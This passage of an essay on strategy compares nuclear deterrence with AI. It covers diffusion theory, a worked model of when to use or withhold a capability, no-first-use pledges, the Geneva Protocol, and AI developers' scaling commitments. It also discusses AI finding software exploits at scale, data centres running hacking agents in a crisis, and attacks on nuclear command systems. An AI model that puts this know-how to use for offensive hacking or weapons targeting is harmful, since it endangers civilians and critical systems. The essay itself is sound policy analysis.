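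The two accounts disagree about when a technology pays off and how widely. A leading sector should pay off early and in a few industries, while a general-purpose technology pays off late, after many industries have changed how they work, so the winner may be a country that invented little of it. Ding puts great weight on skill infrastructure, which a country with a few brilliant laboratories can lack. He uses the term for the schools, universities and professional standards that produce large numbers of competent engineers.

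Ding's most useful case is Japan's failure to overtake the United States. As Wellisz recounts, American policymakers in the 1980s feared that Japan would pull ahead through its strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors. Japan did take the lead in important parts of both industries, but it did not become the leading economy. It should have done better if leading new industries were what counted. Ding argues that the United States stayed ahead because it spread computers through more of its economy, helped by a larger supply of people trained in software.

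One can question how much this case proves. Japan's property and share prices collapsed at the start of the 1990s, and the long slump that followed had causes besides slow adoption of computers. Ding also has only a few industrial revolutions to work with, and a general-purpose technology is easier to identify after it has spread. In a podcast from the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding himself says that his book does not try to fully explain Britain's rise. He wanted to explain how technology enabled that rise, if technology was the driving force.

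In the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Daniel Drezner objects that Ding's theory is apolitical. That seems fair, since governments decide whether to expand universities, whether to protect the firms and workers that a new technology threatens, and how much of a richer economy to spend on armed forces. An account that starts with adoption still needs to explain why some governments allow or encourage it.

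AI could break the pattern, because AI models already help to develop their successors. If that help became strong enough, the first country to build such a model might gain a great deal before its farmers and hospitals had adopted it. Ding's history cannot rule this out, since no earlier technology, including electricity, helped to develop its own successors.

### Armed forces and intelligence services

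In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Allan Dafoe (2021) apply the argument to armed forces. They contrast narrow innovations, such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers, with technologies like electricity, whose military effects arrived late and in many places at once. Electricity gave navies searchlights, radio and better control of their guns, and it made production cheaper in the factories that supplied them. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to be most helpful to armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian AI industry.

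Much of this daily use is office work. In May 2024 the Associated Press reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a generative AI system that the CIA developed. Osiris writes annotated summaries of unclassified material that is publicly or commercially available, and analysts can ask it follow-up questions through a chatbot. An analyst who gets through twice as much foreign news in a morning gives the agency a small advantage that day, and can do so again the next day, whether or not any adversary knows about it.

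The number of users does not show that their judgements improved, and intelligence agencies rarely publish evidence of whether they did. A bad summary could also mislead thousands of people at once. But the case does show that this kind of value is very different from deterrence, because a secret nuclear arsenal deters nobody, while secrecy probably makes a tool for reading foreign newspapers more useful. Armies have also used AI in combat, including in Ukraine and Gaza.

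### Why an idle model loses value

Warheads age slowly. Many modern designs contain tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion. Half of it decays in about twelve years, so technicians replace it from time to time. An AI model's weights do not decay, so the model will give equally good answers in ten years if anyone still has suitable computers, but by then others will probably be able to get the same answers for almost nothing.

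*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of work at the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Across the five tests, the price of a given score fell about 13-fold a year.

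At that rate, a price of *P* today becomes *P* × 13⁻ᵗ after *t* years, halving every ln 2 / ln 13 = 0.27 years, or about 99 days. Prices fall fastest for levels of performance that a model has only just reached, which are the levels an owner would be tempted to hoard. Those prices fall 75-fold a year, halving roughly every two months.

A falling price leaves the answers just as useful, but the owner gains less from being one of the few who can get them. It also lowers *c*, the cost of a run, which makes use more valuable because it becomes worthwhile to run models on more tasks. Roodman and Bye call test scores an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market, and the price of finished work, including human checking, may well fall more slowly.

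Rivals also catch up in quality. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the best models that anyone can download with the best that companies sell access to. On 3 December 2026, the leading downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that a commercial model first reached 93 days earlier. If a company had locked away the best commercial model in early September, its competitors could have downloaded one about as good by December. Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

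These measurements start when a model goes on sale. As Raschka notes, companies may already have had equally good models in private for some time, so their real lead may be longer. Rivals also learn from a released model by studying its answers or seeing what is possible, and they would learn less from a hidden one. Three or four months is therefore only a rough guide to how long a secret would last, but it is much shorter than the decades a state can keep a type of warhead in service.

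An owner may still have reason to hold some capabilities back. A capability that loses half its value in three months may be worth a lot during those months, and the owner could use it to threaten somebody in that time. But a reserve that needs replacing several times a year is expensive, and the income from using today's model helps pay for the next one.

### The earlier contrast in cyber persistence theory

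The closest forerunner of this contrast comes from a debate about hacking. In *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue that American strategists were wrong to carry deterrence over from nuclear weapons to computer networks. Deterrence succeeds when no attack happens, but intrusions on computer networks are constant, and a state that relies on threats to stop them will keep losing secrets and money.

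They distinguish three strategic environments by what makes a state secure in each:

- **Conventional.** Attack and defence are both possible, so a state is secure if it can win a war. Deterrence helps, but a state whose deterrence fails can still defend itself.
- **Nuclear.** No defence is good enough against a large arsenal, so security depends on persuading the other side not to attack.
- **Cyber.** Networks connect everybody and always contain flaws. Each state is constantly within reach of the others, and becomes more secure by finding and exploiting or repairing flaws before they do.

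Some scholars argue that states in cyberspace mostly exploit weaknesses and rarely coerce anyone. A state that steals the design of an aircraft engine, for example, needs no concession from its owner. One theft seldom justifies a war, but thousands of them over a decade may shift the balance of power. In 2018, US Cyber Command, the American military's hacking and network defence organisation, adopted a doctrine of "persistent engagement" that reflects this view.

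Critics doubt both halves of the argument. Joseph Nye, writing in 2017, thought deterrence could work in cyberspace if it included more than threats of punishment, since good defences, shared economic interests and the reputational damage from breaking norms can also dissuade an attacker. Jason Healey warned in 2019 that constant engagement might provoke opponents into doing more, rather than lead them to accept tacit limits as its supporters expected. Lennart Maschmeyer (2021) questioned how much hackers achieve. He argues that an operation can rarely be fast, powerful and well controlled at once, and found that Russia's cyber campaigns against Ukraine had mostly fallen short of their aims.

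Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett accept that deterrence seems to work against cyberattacks as destructive as an armed attack. So even in their account, one technology has both kinds of value, depending on what its owner does with it.

Their theory applies most directly to AI systems that find and exploit software flaws, because these simply speed up the activity it describes. It fits other uses of AI less well, because it derives constant action from constant contact between opponents. A hospital that uses AI to schedule operations is not in contact with a foreign state, and no opponent has to respond. If the hospital holds back, it loses output and the experience its staff would have gained. The case for constant use of AI therefore reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons, and it could hold even if Maschmeyer is right about hacking.

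### Whether AI has value in reserve too

A visible lead in AI might benefit its owner even before the owner uses it. A rival that expects to lose a race may not enter it, or may accept worse terms in a negotiation because it fears what the leader could do later. This is value held in reserve, and some of it probably exists already.

An AI lead's power to discourage rivals depends unusually heavily on use. Rivals believe in the lead because they can try the products and see the test results. Two detonations in 1945 made nuclear threats credible for decades, but a test score from 2025 no longer convinces rivals at the end of 2026, so an owner who wants the lead to keep discouraging them has to keep demonstrating new models.

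A visible lead can also make a rival compete harder instead of giving up. The United States responded to Japan's success in semiconductors by negotiating a trade agreement in 1986 and helping American manufacturers set up a joint research consortium, Sematech, the next year. A weaker rival has more reason to give up if it thinks the gap is permanent, and a gap of a few months gives it little reason to think so.

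Computers have a stronger form of reserve value, because the chips used to answer customers' questions in peacetime could run thousands of hacking agents or military planning systems in a crisis. An opponent would be wise to take that into account. Industrial economies have long had a reserve of this kind. American car makers stopped building civilian cars in February 1942 and turned to tanks, trucks and aircraft engines. Their ability to do so already had some value to the United States while they were still selling cars. Data centres could switch much faster, perhaps within hours. Everyday work pays for the chips, so the owners have no reason to keep them idle in the meantime.

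## When holding a capability back pays more than using it

An intelligence service that has secretly turned an enemy spy can use him to pass on one big lie. The enemy will probably stop trusting him afterwards, so the service should save him for something important. But if it waits too long, the enemy may find him out first. Axelrod's *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, first published in 1979, treats double agents, broken codes and new weapons as versions of this problem. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) turned the idea into a model of when to use a hacking capability. With one addition, the model can be used to compare a nuclear arsenal with AI.

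### The model

Time passes in periods, say years. Each period brings a stake *s*, which is what the owner would gain by using the capability now. The owner knows today's stake, but only the odds of the later ones. Three other quantities matter:

- *P*, which Axelrod and Iliev call persistence, is the chance that the capability still works next period if the owner does not use it.
- *S*, or stealth, is the chance that it still works next period if the owner does use it.
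- *w* is the discount factor. At 0.9, a gain next year counts for 90% of the same gain today.

Let *V* be the capability's long-run value to an owner who manages it well. Using it now pays *s* + *wSV*, and holding it pays *wPV*. The owner should therefore use it when the stake reaches the threshold

*T* = *wV*(*P* − *S*).

Axelrod and Iliev do not print this formula, but it follows from theirs. To find *V*, let *u* be the share of periods in which the stake reaches the threshold, and *g* the average stake in those periods. Then *V* = *u*(*g* + *wSV*) + (1 − *u*)*wPV*, which rearranges to

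*V* = *ug* / [1 − *wP* + *uw*(*P* − *S*)].

In the main illustration, a die roll sets the stake from 1 to 6. With *P* at 0.8, *S* at 0.4 and *w* at 0.9, an owner who uses the capability every time gets a long-run value of 5.47. Waiting for a six yields only 2.94, because the capability has often stopped working by then. The best policy is to use it on a 3 or higher, which yields 5.77. The formula gives the same policy, since the threshold is 0.9 × 5.77 × 0.4, or about 2.08, and 3 is the lowest roll above it.

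Persistence and stealth both make a capability more valuable, but persistence raises the threshold for using it by making waiting safer, while stealth lowers the threshold by leaving less to gain from waiting. If *S* rises to 0.8 in the die example, the owner should use the capability on every roll. Rare but very large stakes also favour patience. If the six faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner with *S* at 0.4 should wait for a roll worth at least 8, which comes up half the time.

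### The rare-earth cutoff of 2010

One of the four cases in the paper concerns an export cutoff rather than hacking. In September 2010, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with Japanese patrol ships near disputed islands. Two weeks after the collision, China stopped shipping Japan rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for electronics and cars. China controlled 97% of the world's rare earth exports. Japan released the captain within days.

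Axelrod and Iliev think China acted too early. Other countries had been willing to close their own mines and buy cheaply from China, so its ability to cut them off would probably have lasted for years if China had not used it (high *P*). Once China did, importers invested in other suppliers (low *S*). A capability like this is worth using only when the stakes are high, and the dispute over a trawler captain does not seem to meet that threshold.

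Some analysts doubt that there was an embargo, and blame the shortage on a cut in export quotas that China had announced in July. In reply, Wang, Cook and Teixeira's *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions* cites a Japanese government survey in which all 31 firms that said they traded in rare earths reported obstacles. It adds that traders had not expected the quotas to run out before late October. This evidence seems enough to establish that officials held shipments back. Wang and colleagues also think Beijing improvised, which fits the view that nobody had weighed the captain's release against future stakes.

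The weaker part of the argument is the claim that China lost the ability to do this again. According to The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026), China began restricting exports to Japan again in late 2025, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan. By June 2026, China had sent Japan no dysprosium or terbium, two rare earths used in strong magnets, all year. It still had more than 90% of the later stages of production, although its share of mining had fallen to about 60%. So *S* was clearly higher than Axelrod and Iliev supposed, and China lost less leverage by restricting exports in 2010 than they thought. It may still have lost some, because Japanese firms had learned to recycle metal since 2010 and Takaichi had not retracted her remarks.

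China has also gained from not using its export controls. It introduced them in April 2025, widened them that October, and then suspended part of them under a deal with the United States. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that in November Beijing prolonged the suspension by only two months. By keeping the suspension short, China reminds the United States that the controls can return if the deal breaks down.

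### Adding a payoff for deterrence

The original model has no place for that kind of benefit, which is value in reserve. Its owner holds a capability back only in order to use it later, and usually in secret. The following extension is not in Axelrod and Iliev's paper. Let *D* be what the owner gains in each period in which the capability deters somebody by going unused. Holding now pays *D* + *wPV*, and the threshold becomes

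*T* = *D* + *wV*(*P* − *S*).

The numerator of the value formula also gains a term, becoming *ug* + (1 − *u*)*D*. If the owner never uses the capability, *u* is zero and *V* is *D*/(1 − *wP*).

Suppose stakes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and *w* is 0.9. For something like a nuclear arsenal, let *P* be 0.99, because warheads last a long time in storage and submarines are hard to find. Let *S* be 0.1, because a state that fires at a nuclear-armed rival probably won't have a working deterrent afterwards. Let *D* be 0.2, well below the average stake of 0.5. If the owner never fires, *V* is 0.2/0.109, or about 1.83. The threshold is 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.83 × 0.89, or about 1.67. No stake is above 1, so the owner never fires.

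For something like AI, let *P* be 0.7, because rivals catch up with an idle model within months. Survival here refers to the owner's advantage, not the model file. Let *S* be 0.95, because running the model pays for its successor and teaches the owner how to improve it. Axelrod and Iliev describe stealth as the lower of the two probabilities, so putting *S* above *P* is a further departure from their model. Let *D* be zero. If the owner always uses the AI, *V* is 0.5/0.145, or about 3.45, and the threshold is about −0.78. Because the threshold is negative, the owner does better to run the AI even on days when nothing is at stake. An owner who used it only for stakes above 0.5 would get about 1.46, less than half as much.

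*D* counts only what the owner would lose by using the capability, so it stays at zero even though a visible lead in AI probably discourages some rivals. A company that sells access to its best model still has that lead, so discouraging rivals gives it no reason to hold the model back.

The numbers are invented, and changing them can change the result. Without the deterrent payoff, the arsenal's threshold falls to about 0.60 and the owner fires in 40% of periods, so durability and a large penalty for use are not enough to stop the owner from firing. In this example, *D* must be at least 0.12 to rule out firing entirely. With the AI's values of *P* and *S*, *D* would have to be about 2.55 to rule out use, which is far more than the largest stake.

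The first atomic bombs loosely fit this pattern. Before Hiroshima the weapon was secret and Japan had no bomb to retaliate with, so *S* was high and *D* was zero. The United States used the bomb within weeks of testing it. By the time the Soviet Union had a nuclear force, both values had changed, though the physics of the weapon was much the same.

### Capabilities in between

A software exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the vendor has not yet fixed. There is some evidence for the values of *P* and *S* in this case. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, obtained data on more than 200 such exploits and found that they lasted 6.9 years on average. If the risk of losing one is the same every year, *P* is about 0.87. For exploits in use, Axelrod and Iliev cite an average attack length of 312 days, which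 on the same assumption makes *S* about 0.31. In the table, which compares the exploit with the other examples, its *D* is zero because its owner keeps it secret.

| Example | *P* | *S* | *D* | Threshold *T* | Share of periods in which the owner uses it | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arsenal | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 1.67 | 0% | 1.83 |
| Arsenal without deterrence | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 | 40% | 0.75 |
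| Zero-day exploit | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.41 | 59% | 0.81 |
| AI | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.78 | 100% | 3.45 |

A stake of 1 may be a very different amount in each row, so the last column does not show that AI is worth more than an arsenal. The thresholds are more useful, and they suggest that the bomb and AI differ in degree. The model has no boundary between weapons and tools, and a capability can move from one end of the table towards the other if *P*, *S* or *D* changes.

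Attackers probably already have less reason to hold exploits back. Axelrod and Iliev predicted that if more people searched for flaws, each exploit would last a shorter time and its owner would use it sooner. AI has greatly increased the searching. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports that through most of 2025 the number of flaws found by AI was in the single or double digits, whereas Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found over 500. The blog post *Vulnerabilities and exploits* explains why this should hurt anyone with a secret stockpile. When experts had to read code by hand, attackers and defenders each covered a small part of it and seldom found the same flaws. AI can cover nearly all of it, so defenders will find and fix much of what attackers are saving. If that cut *P* to 0.5 and left *S* unchanged, the threshold would fall from 0.41 to about 0.12,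 or to about 0.18 if *S* fell in proportion.

That effect may be delayed, because many owners of old equipment install fixes late or never. An exploit can therefore keep working against a neglected factory controller long after it has stopped working against a bank.

An exploit may work only a few times, but the AI model that found it can keep looking for others. The model's owner could therefore sensibly save some exploits and still run the model every day. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic held back the model rather than the flaws it found. While the public waited for access, Anthropic ran the model in Project Glasswing to find flaws in other people's software so that the owners could fix them.

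### What the model leaves out

The arsenal example makes firing look far too attractive, most obviously because it leaves out retaliation. In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin criticize Axelrod and Iliev for omitting the losses that follow when a victim discovers an attack. The criticism is partly unfair, because Axelrod and Iliev say that an owner should subtract such losses when estimating the gain, but it is clearer to give the losses their own term. If the owner suffers a loss *L* next period whenever the capability does not survive use, the threshold rises by *w*(1 − *S*)*L*. With *L* at ten times the largest stake, the arsenal's threshold rises from 1.67 to about 9.8.

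Paulson and Griffin also object that real stakes are not independent, like rolls of a die, since a crisis today makes a crisis tomorrow more likely. When they simulated a gain that drifted up and down at random, bigger swings favoured earlier use. However, they picked the best moment after seeing each whole sequence of gains, which no real owner can do. They are still right that stakes are linked over time, which gives an owner in a worsening crisis a reason to wait that the die does not capture.

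Holding a capability can also be expensive. Tierney, Wilson and colleagues estimated in *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* that keeping at least five cyber weapons in working order would cost $125 million to $375 million over five years, or roughly $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year. Such costs are subtracted from *D*, as are expected losses from accidents during storage. Expected losses from accidents during use are subtracted from *s*. The original model has no separate term for either.

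The calculation also leaves out harm to anyone but the capability's owner, so a threshold for use that suits the attacker can be far too low for everyone else. In 2017, Russian military hackers aimed the NotPetya attack at Ukraine, but it also shut down shipping terminals in other countries.

The most serious omission is probably the rival's response, which Axelrod and Iliev leave to future research. Their model takes *P* as given, but an arsenal's chance of surviving depends on whether the other side attacks it. In the example above, if *P* drops below about 0.91, the threshold drops below 1 and the owner would fire when the stakes are highest (leaving retaliation aside). The rival can see this, which gives it more reason to fear for its own forces. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, studied how a small initial chance of attack might grow as each side reacts to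 the other's fears, which a model with one decision-maker cannot show.

It also assumes that the owner has only one way to use the capability. But a state could explode one warhead over an empty sea or a hundred over cities, with very different consequences. Uses of AI vary even more. Summarising newspapers leaves a model as useful as before, while shutting down a rival's power grid might work only once, because the rival would then rebuild its defences. The two tasks need separate values of *P*, *S* and *D*, even if the same model performs both on the same chips.

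## No-first-use pledges and whether AI has a first use

A state that makes a no-first-use pledge promises not to use nuclear weapons first but keeps the right to retaliate with them. People often confuse this pledge with a "sole purpose" declaration, in which a government states that its weapons exist only to deter or answer a nuclear attack. A government could fire first without contradicting that declaration if it thought a nuclear attack was coming. Assurances to non-nuclear states instead depend on the target. The state promises not to use nuclear weapons against countries that have none, usually with exceptions.

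### Who has made the pledge

China has pledged no first use of nuclear weapons since it first tested one in 1964. It restated the policy in a white paper in November 2025, and China Daily reports that a foreign ministry spokesman repeated it in April 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wants the recognised nuclear powers to promise not to use nuclear weapons first against each other "at any time and under any circumstances". India's 2003 doctrine also pledges no first use, but makes an exception for a major attack with chemical or biological weapons. In 2019 India's defence minister said that future policy would depend on circumstances.

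The United States has never pledged no first use. The Biden administration considered no first use and sole purpose in its 2022 review and rejected them as too risky. Washington now seems to be moving further from such a pledge. *Pentagon Drafting New Nuclear Strategy To Expand Options for Tactical Nuclear Weapons* (DeCamp, 2026) relays an NBC News report that officials were drafting a strategy with more emphasis on tactical weapons, which are meant for the battlefield rather than for distant cities and missile silos.

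The Soviet Union pledged in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, and Russia dropped the pledge in 1993. According to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), Russia's current doctrine, from November 2024, appears to widen the range of situations in which it might use nuclear weapons. These include a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty or territory.

Most other governments would like more states to make the pledge. CND Salisbury's *President of the NPT Review Conference responds to push for NFU* quotes the first draft of an outcome document for the May 2026 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That draft called on all nuclear-weapon states to declare no first use and to adapt their forces to match.

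### What the pledge does to deterrence

Supporters mainly argue that the pledge makes a rival less tempted to strike first out of fear. In the inequality for deterrence, with a gain of 10, a loss of 1,000 and a 2% chance of punishment, the threat fails once the attacker sees more than about a 1% chance of being struck even if it doesn't attack. A believable pledge that reduced this perceived chance from 1.5% to 0.5% would restore deterrence, even if no warheads were removed.

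The same numbers support the main objection to a no-first-use pledge. The United States has long hinted that it might answer a conventional invasion of an ally with nuclear weapons. If an invader with the same stakes puts the chance of that at 2%, the threat deters the invasion, because any chance above about 1% is enough. A pledge that cut the chance to 0.5% would make the invasion worthwhile to the invader.

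This was the main issue in a 1982 debate in *Foreign Affairs*. Four former American officials, including Robert McNamara and George Kennan, urged NATO to move towards no first use and strengthen its conventional forces. Four West Germans replied that the pledge would make a conventional war more likely, and that such a war would also devastate their country.

The other common objection is that nobody will believe the pledge, since a government that is losing a war can break it within minutes. Western governments mostly disbelieved the Soviet pledge, and East German records found after reunification suggest they were right, because Warsaw Pact exercises had continued to rehearse early nuclear strikes. This objection is hard to reconcile with the worry about allies, since a pledge that nobody believes is unlikely to encourage an invader. Critics could hold both views if they expect allies to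 believe the pledge and enemies not to, in which case an ally that felt abandoned might build its own bomb.

In *Remarks by China H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian*, Shen offers to negotiate a legally binding no-first-use treaty if the United States doubts China's commitment. A treaty would make breaking the promise more politically damaging, but inspectors can't check an intention. The way a state keeps its weapons is probably better evidence of what it intends. Kristensen and Korda think that China stores the vast majority of its roughly 620 warheads apart from their launchers, which makes a sudden first strike harder, but they estimate that it may now have deployed up to 34. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, reports an American allegation that a third of the silos at China's new bases contain missiles. This evidence is ambiguous, because a state might deploy warheads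 and fill silos for purely defensive reasons if it fears losing its missiles in a first strike.

### Four things the pledge presupposes

A promise of this kind makes sense only if several things are true of the weapon:

- **Use is a discrete event.** A warhead either detonates or it does not. If "use" included threats, as Ellsberg preferred, every nuclear power would arguably have used its weapons already.
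- **Everyone can tell whether it has happened.** Satellites and seismic stations detect nuclear explosions, though it could take longer to establish who was responsible.
- **It has not yet happened in the conflict.** The pledge concerns the first detonation, and lapses after the other side's.
- **The weapon keeps most of its value after the promise.** A state that gives up striking first can still deter a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate.

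The model of when to use a capability gives a rough measure of that last condition. In the invented example, a promise not to fire would leave the arsenal's value to its owner unchanged, while a promise to leave the AI idle would cut the AI's value from 3.45 to zero.

### Why a general pledge fails for AI

If two governments promised not to be the first to use AI against each other, they would have to decide which of the many millions of AI runs each day counted as first use. Limiting the promise to military use would only partly solve this problem, because armies use AI to translate, schedule repairs and sort photographs, and any of these might contribute to an attack.

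Even if both sides agreed on a definition of first use, neither could tell whether the other had complied. A data centre used to plan an air raid looks the same from outside as one used to answer tax questions. Even after an attack, the victim may never learn whether a model helped to choose the target.

The promise would also come too late. American intelligence analysts already use AI to summarise foreign news, so the first use would have happened before any new crisis began. Both governments could agree to stop using AI and count any later use as the first, but they would lose most of the benefits they bought it for.

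A narrower definition can address some of these failures by picking out a use that has not happened yet and that states can do without, but it can't make a hidden use visible.

### Poison gas, a weapon from an everyday industry

Negotiators in the 1920s had a similar problem with chemicals. Factories used many of the substances that had killed soldiers in the First World War. Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) describes a developed chemical industry as a symbol of national power in that decade. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2026) recounts that in 1920 a League of Nations commission of military officers judged that limits on peacetime production would not prevent wartime use, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question.

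The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war, but not their production or stockpiling. The parties agreed to be bound "as between themselves". Zanders explains that this wording made the Protocol a contract, so if one side broke it, the other could retaliate in kind. Many governments added reservations that stated this right explicitly. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's page *Geneva Protocol* concludes that the reservations and the contractual wording turned the ban into a no-first-use agreement.

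A technology in constant civilian use can have a first use if the rule applies to a purpose rather than to the technology itself. Releasing chlorine over a trench counts as first use even though water plants use chlorine all the time. Gas had already killed on a huge scale, but states could count first use anew in the next war. Soldiers under attack generally knew they had been gassed, although outsiders sometimes needed investigators to confirm it. During the Iran–Iraq War, the United Nations set up a mechanism to examine such allegations.

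Pledges not to use poison gas first have a mixed record. In the Second World War the main powers in Europe kept large stocks of gas and did not use them against each other's armies. But Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China, against opponents who had little ability to retaliate with gas. This suggests that fear of retaliation did much to prevent the use of gas, and the pledges perhaps less.

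The treaties of 1972 and 1993 went beyond a rule against first use by banning biological and chemical weapons altogether. Each party promises "never under any circumstances" to use them, even in retaliation. Most states have since withdrawn their reservations to the Protocol, but NTI lists the United States, China and India among those that had not.

### Attacks on nuclear command systems

A promise not to be the first to use AI against nuclear command systems follows the Protocol's method of specifying a purpose. It differs from agreements on human control of nuclear launch, which concern a state's own decision to fire. States making the promise would give up little, since they could still use AI for everything else. Supporters of counterforce would object because they want to be able to disable an enemy's command system.

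Violations of such a pledge would be hard to detect. An intruder who has entered a network to spy can often use the same access to sabotage it, and the victim may not discover either. Proving that an AI had found the way in would be harder still, but a pledge covering every digital intrusion, with or without AI, would not require that proof. Whether a person or a program was responsible would

matter little to a government whose early-warning radar went blank in a crisis. In 2014 Richard Danzig, a former American navy secretary, proposed that the major nuclear powers agree to stay out of each other's nuclear command systems.

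Limiting such a pledge to first use also seems to be a mistake. If one state interferes with another's command system and the other responds in kind, two nuclear powers are left unsure what is happening to their own forces. The wording of the later chemical and biological weapons treaties, which bind each party regardless of what the others do, fits this case better.

Some American early-warning satellites also help to fight conventional wars. An enemy might attack them for that reason, and the United States might misunderstand why.

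### New kinds of autonomous weapon

States could also promise not to be the first to field a named class of autonomous weapon, meaning one that selects and attacks targets without further human orders. "First use" would then mean putting the weapon into service, which happens before any battle. Some classes have already been fielded. Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it, dates from the 1990s.

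A pledge therefore has to cover a new class of machine that outsiders can recognise. Large, unusual machines are the best candidates. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo with no crew, needs a special submarine to carry it. Kristensen and Korda report that Russia launched one of these submarines in November 2025 and might bring it into service in late 2026, so a pledge covering such torpedoes would have to come very soon.

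With small drones, the difference between remote control and autonomy may be a software update. A rival could build thousands of remotely controlled drones, keep its promise for years and then convert them overnight. Keeping the promise would also become a military disadvantage if enemy jamming cut the link to the operators, because only the prohibited autonomous drones would still work.

### Developers who hold back if their rivals do

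Companies have also made promises. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy committing it to pause development or deployment if its models reached certain levels of ability before it had adequate safeguards. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what it will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second case, Anthropic would match their precautions before going on.

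The company's main reason is that a lone pause could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It concedes that this situation had not yet arisen. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) adds that it was hard to tell when a model had reached the thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but these results could not establish whether the risk was low or high. Longer laboratory studies finished only after stronger models had appeared. Some safeguards also seemed impossible for one company to achieve, such as protecting a model's weights from the most capable states.

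Williams and Freund worry in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the change makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a believable warning because it required a sacrifice by the company, and they doubt that a report admitting high risk would attract the same attention. Other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, describes outsiders who now regard any laboratory's safety commitments as worthless.

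Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the update more favourably. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to have paused in any case, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. The old rule also gave the company a motive to deny that a model had reached a threshold. The old promise was conditional too, since a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Reservations to the Geneva Protocol similarly released a state from its pledge if its enemy had used gas.

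The biggest change in Anthropic's policy is the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic would hold back until a rival failed to, as in a no-first-use pledge. Under the new one, it will hold back once its rivals do, unless it is well ahead. If two nuclear powers each promise to refrain as long as the other does, neither fires, because neither has fired yet, but two AI developers could make the same promise and keep racing for years without breaking it, because both are already racing.

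Somebody then has to slow down first, and Anthropic did so later in the year. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He calls this very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay shows that a company can exercise some restraint alone, though six weeks is far shorter than the open-ended pause in the old policy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

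Rivals would need to know that the delay was real before they followed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had committed Anthropic in September to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's so they could check whether it kept its promises. They had begun work by November. Anthropic has also promised to match competitors' precautions, but it can't apply that promise without similar evidence from inside those companies.

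## Use thresholds: the line around nuclear weapons and the search for one in AI

The United States has never pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, yet it used none in Korea, Vietnam, Iraq or Afghanistan. Strategists explain this partly by a use threshold, a line both sides recognise between the means of fighting already in use and a kind that nobody has used yet. Enemies can keep to such a line without signing anything. If AI had a use threshold, states might be able to limit its use even where a pledge would fail.

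### Why "none" is easier to keep than "only small ones"

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet somebody in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Economists call such an answer a focal point, because each person picks it expecting the other to do the same. Two enemies who both want to keep a war limited have a similar problem. They can hardly negotiate while fighting, so each has to guess which limit the other will respect.

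A limit of zero nuclear weapons is easy for each side to guess, and any nuclear explosion would break it. A limit of "only small ones" leaves open how small, how many and against which targets. If one side settles on 5 kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb, its opponent has no reason to expect 5 rather than 3 or 10, and during a battle may not be able to tell a 5-kiloton explosion from a 7-kiloton one.

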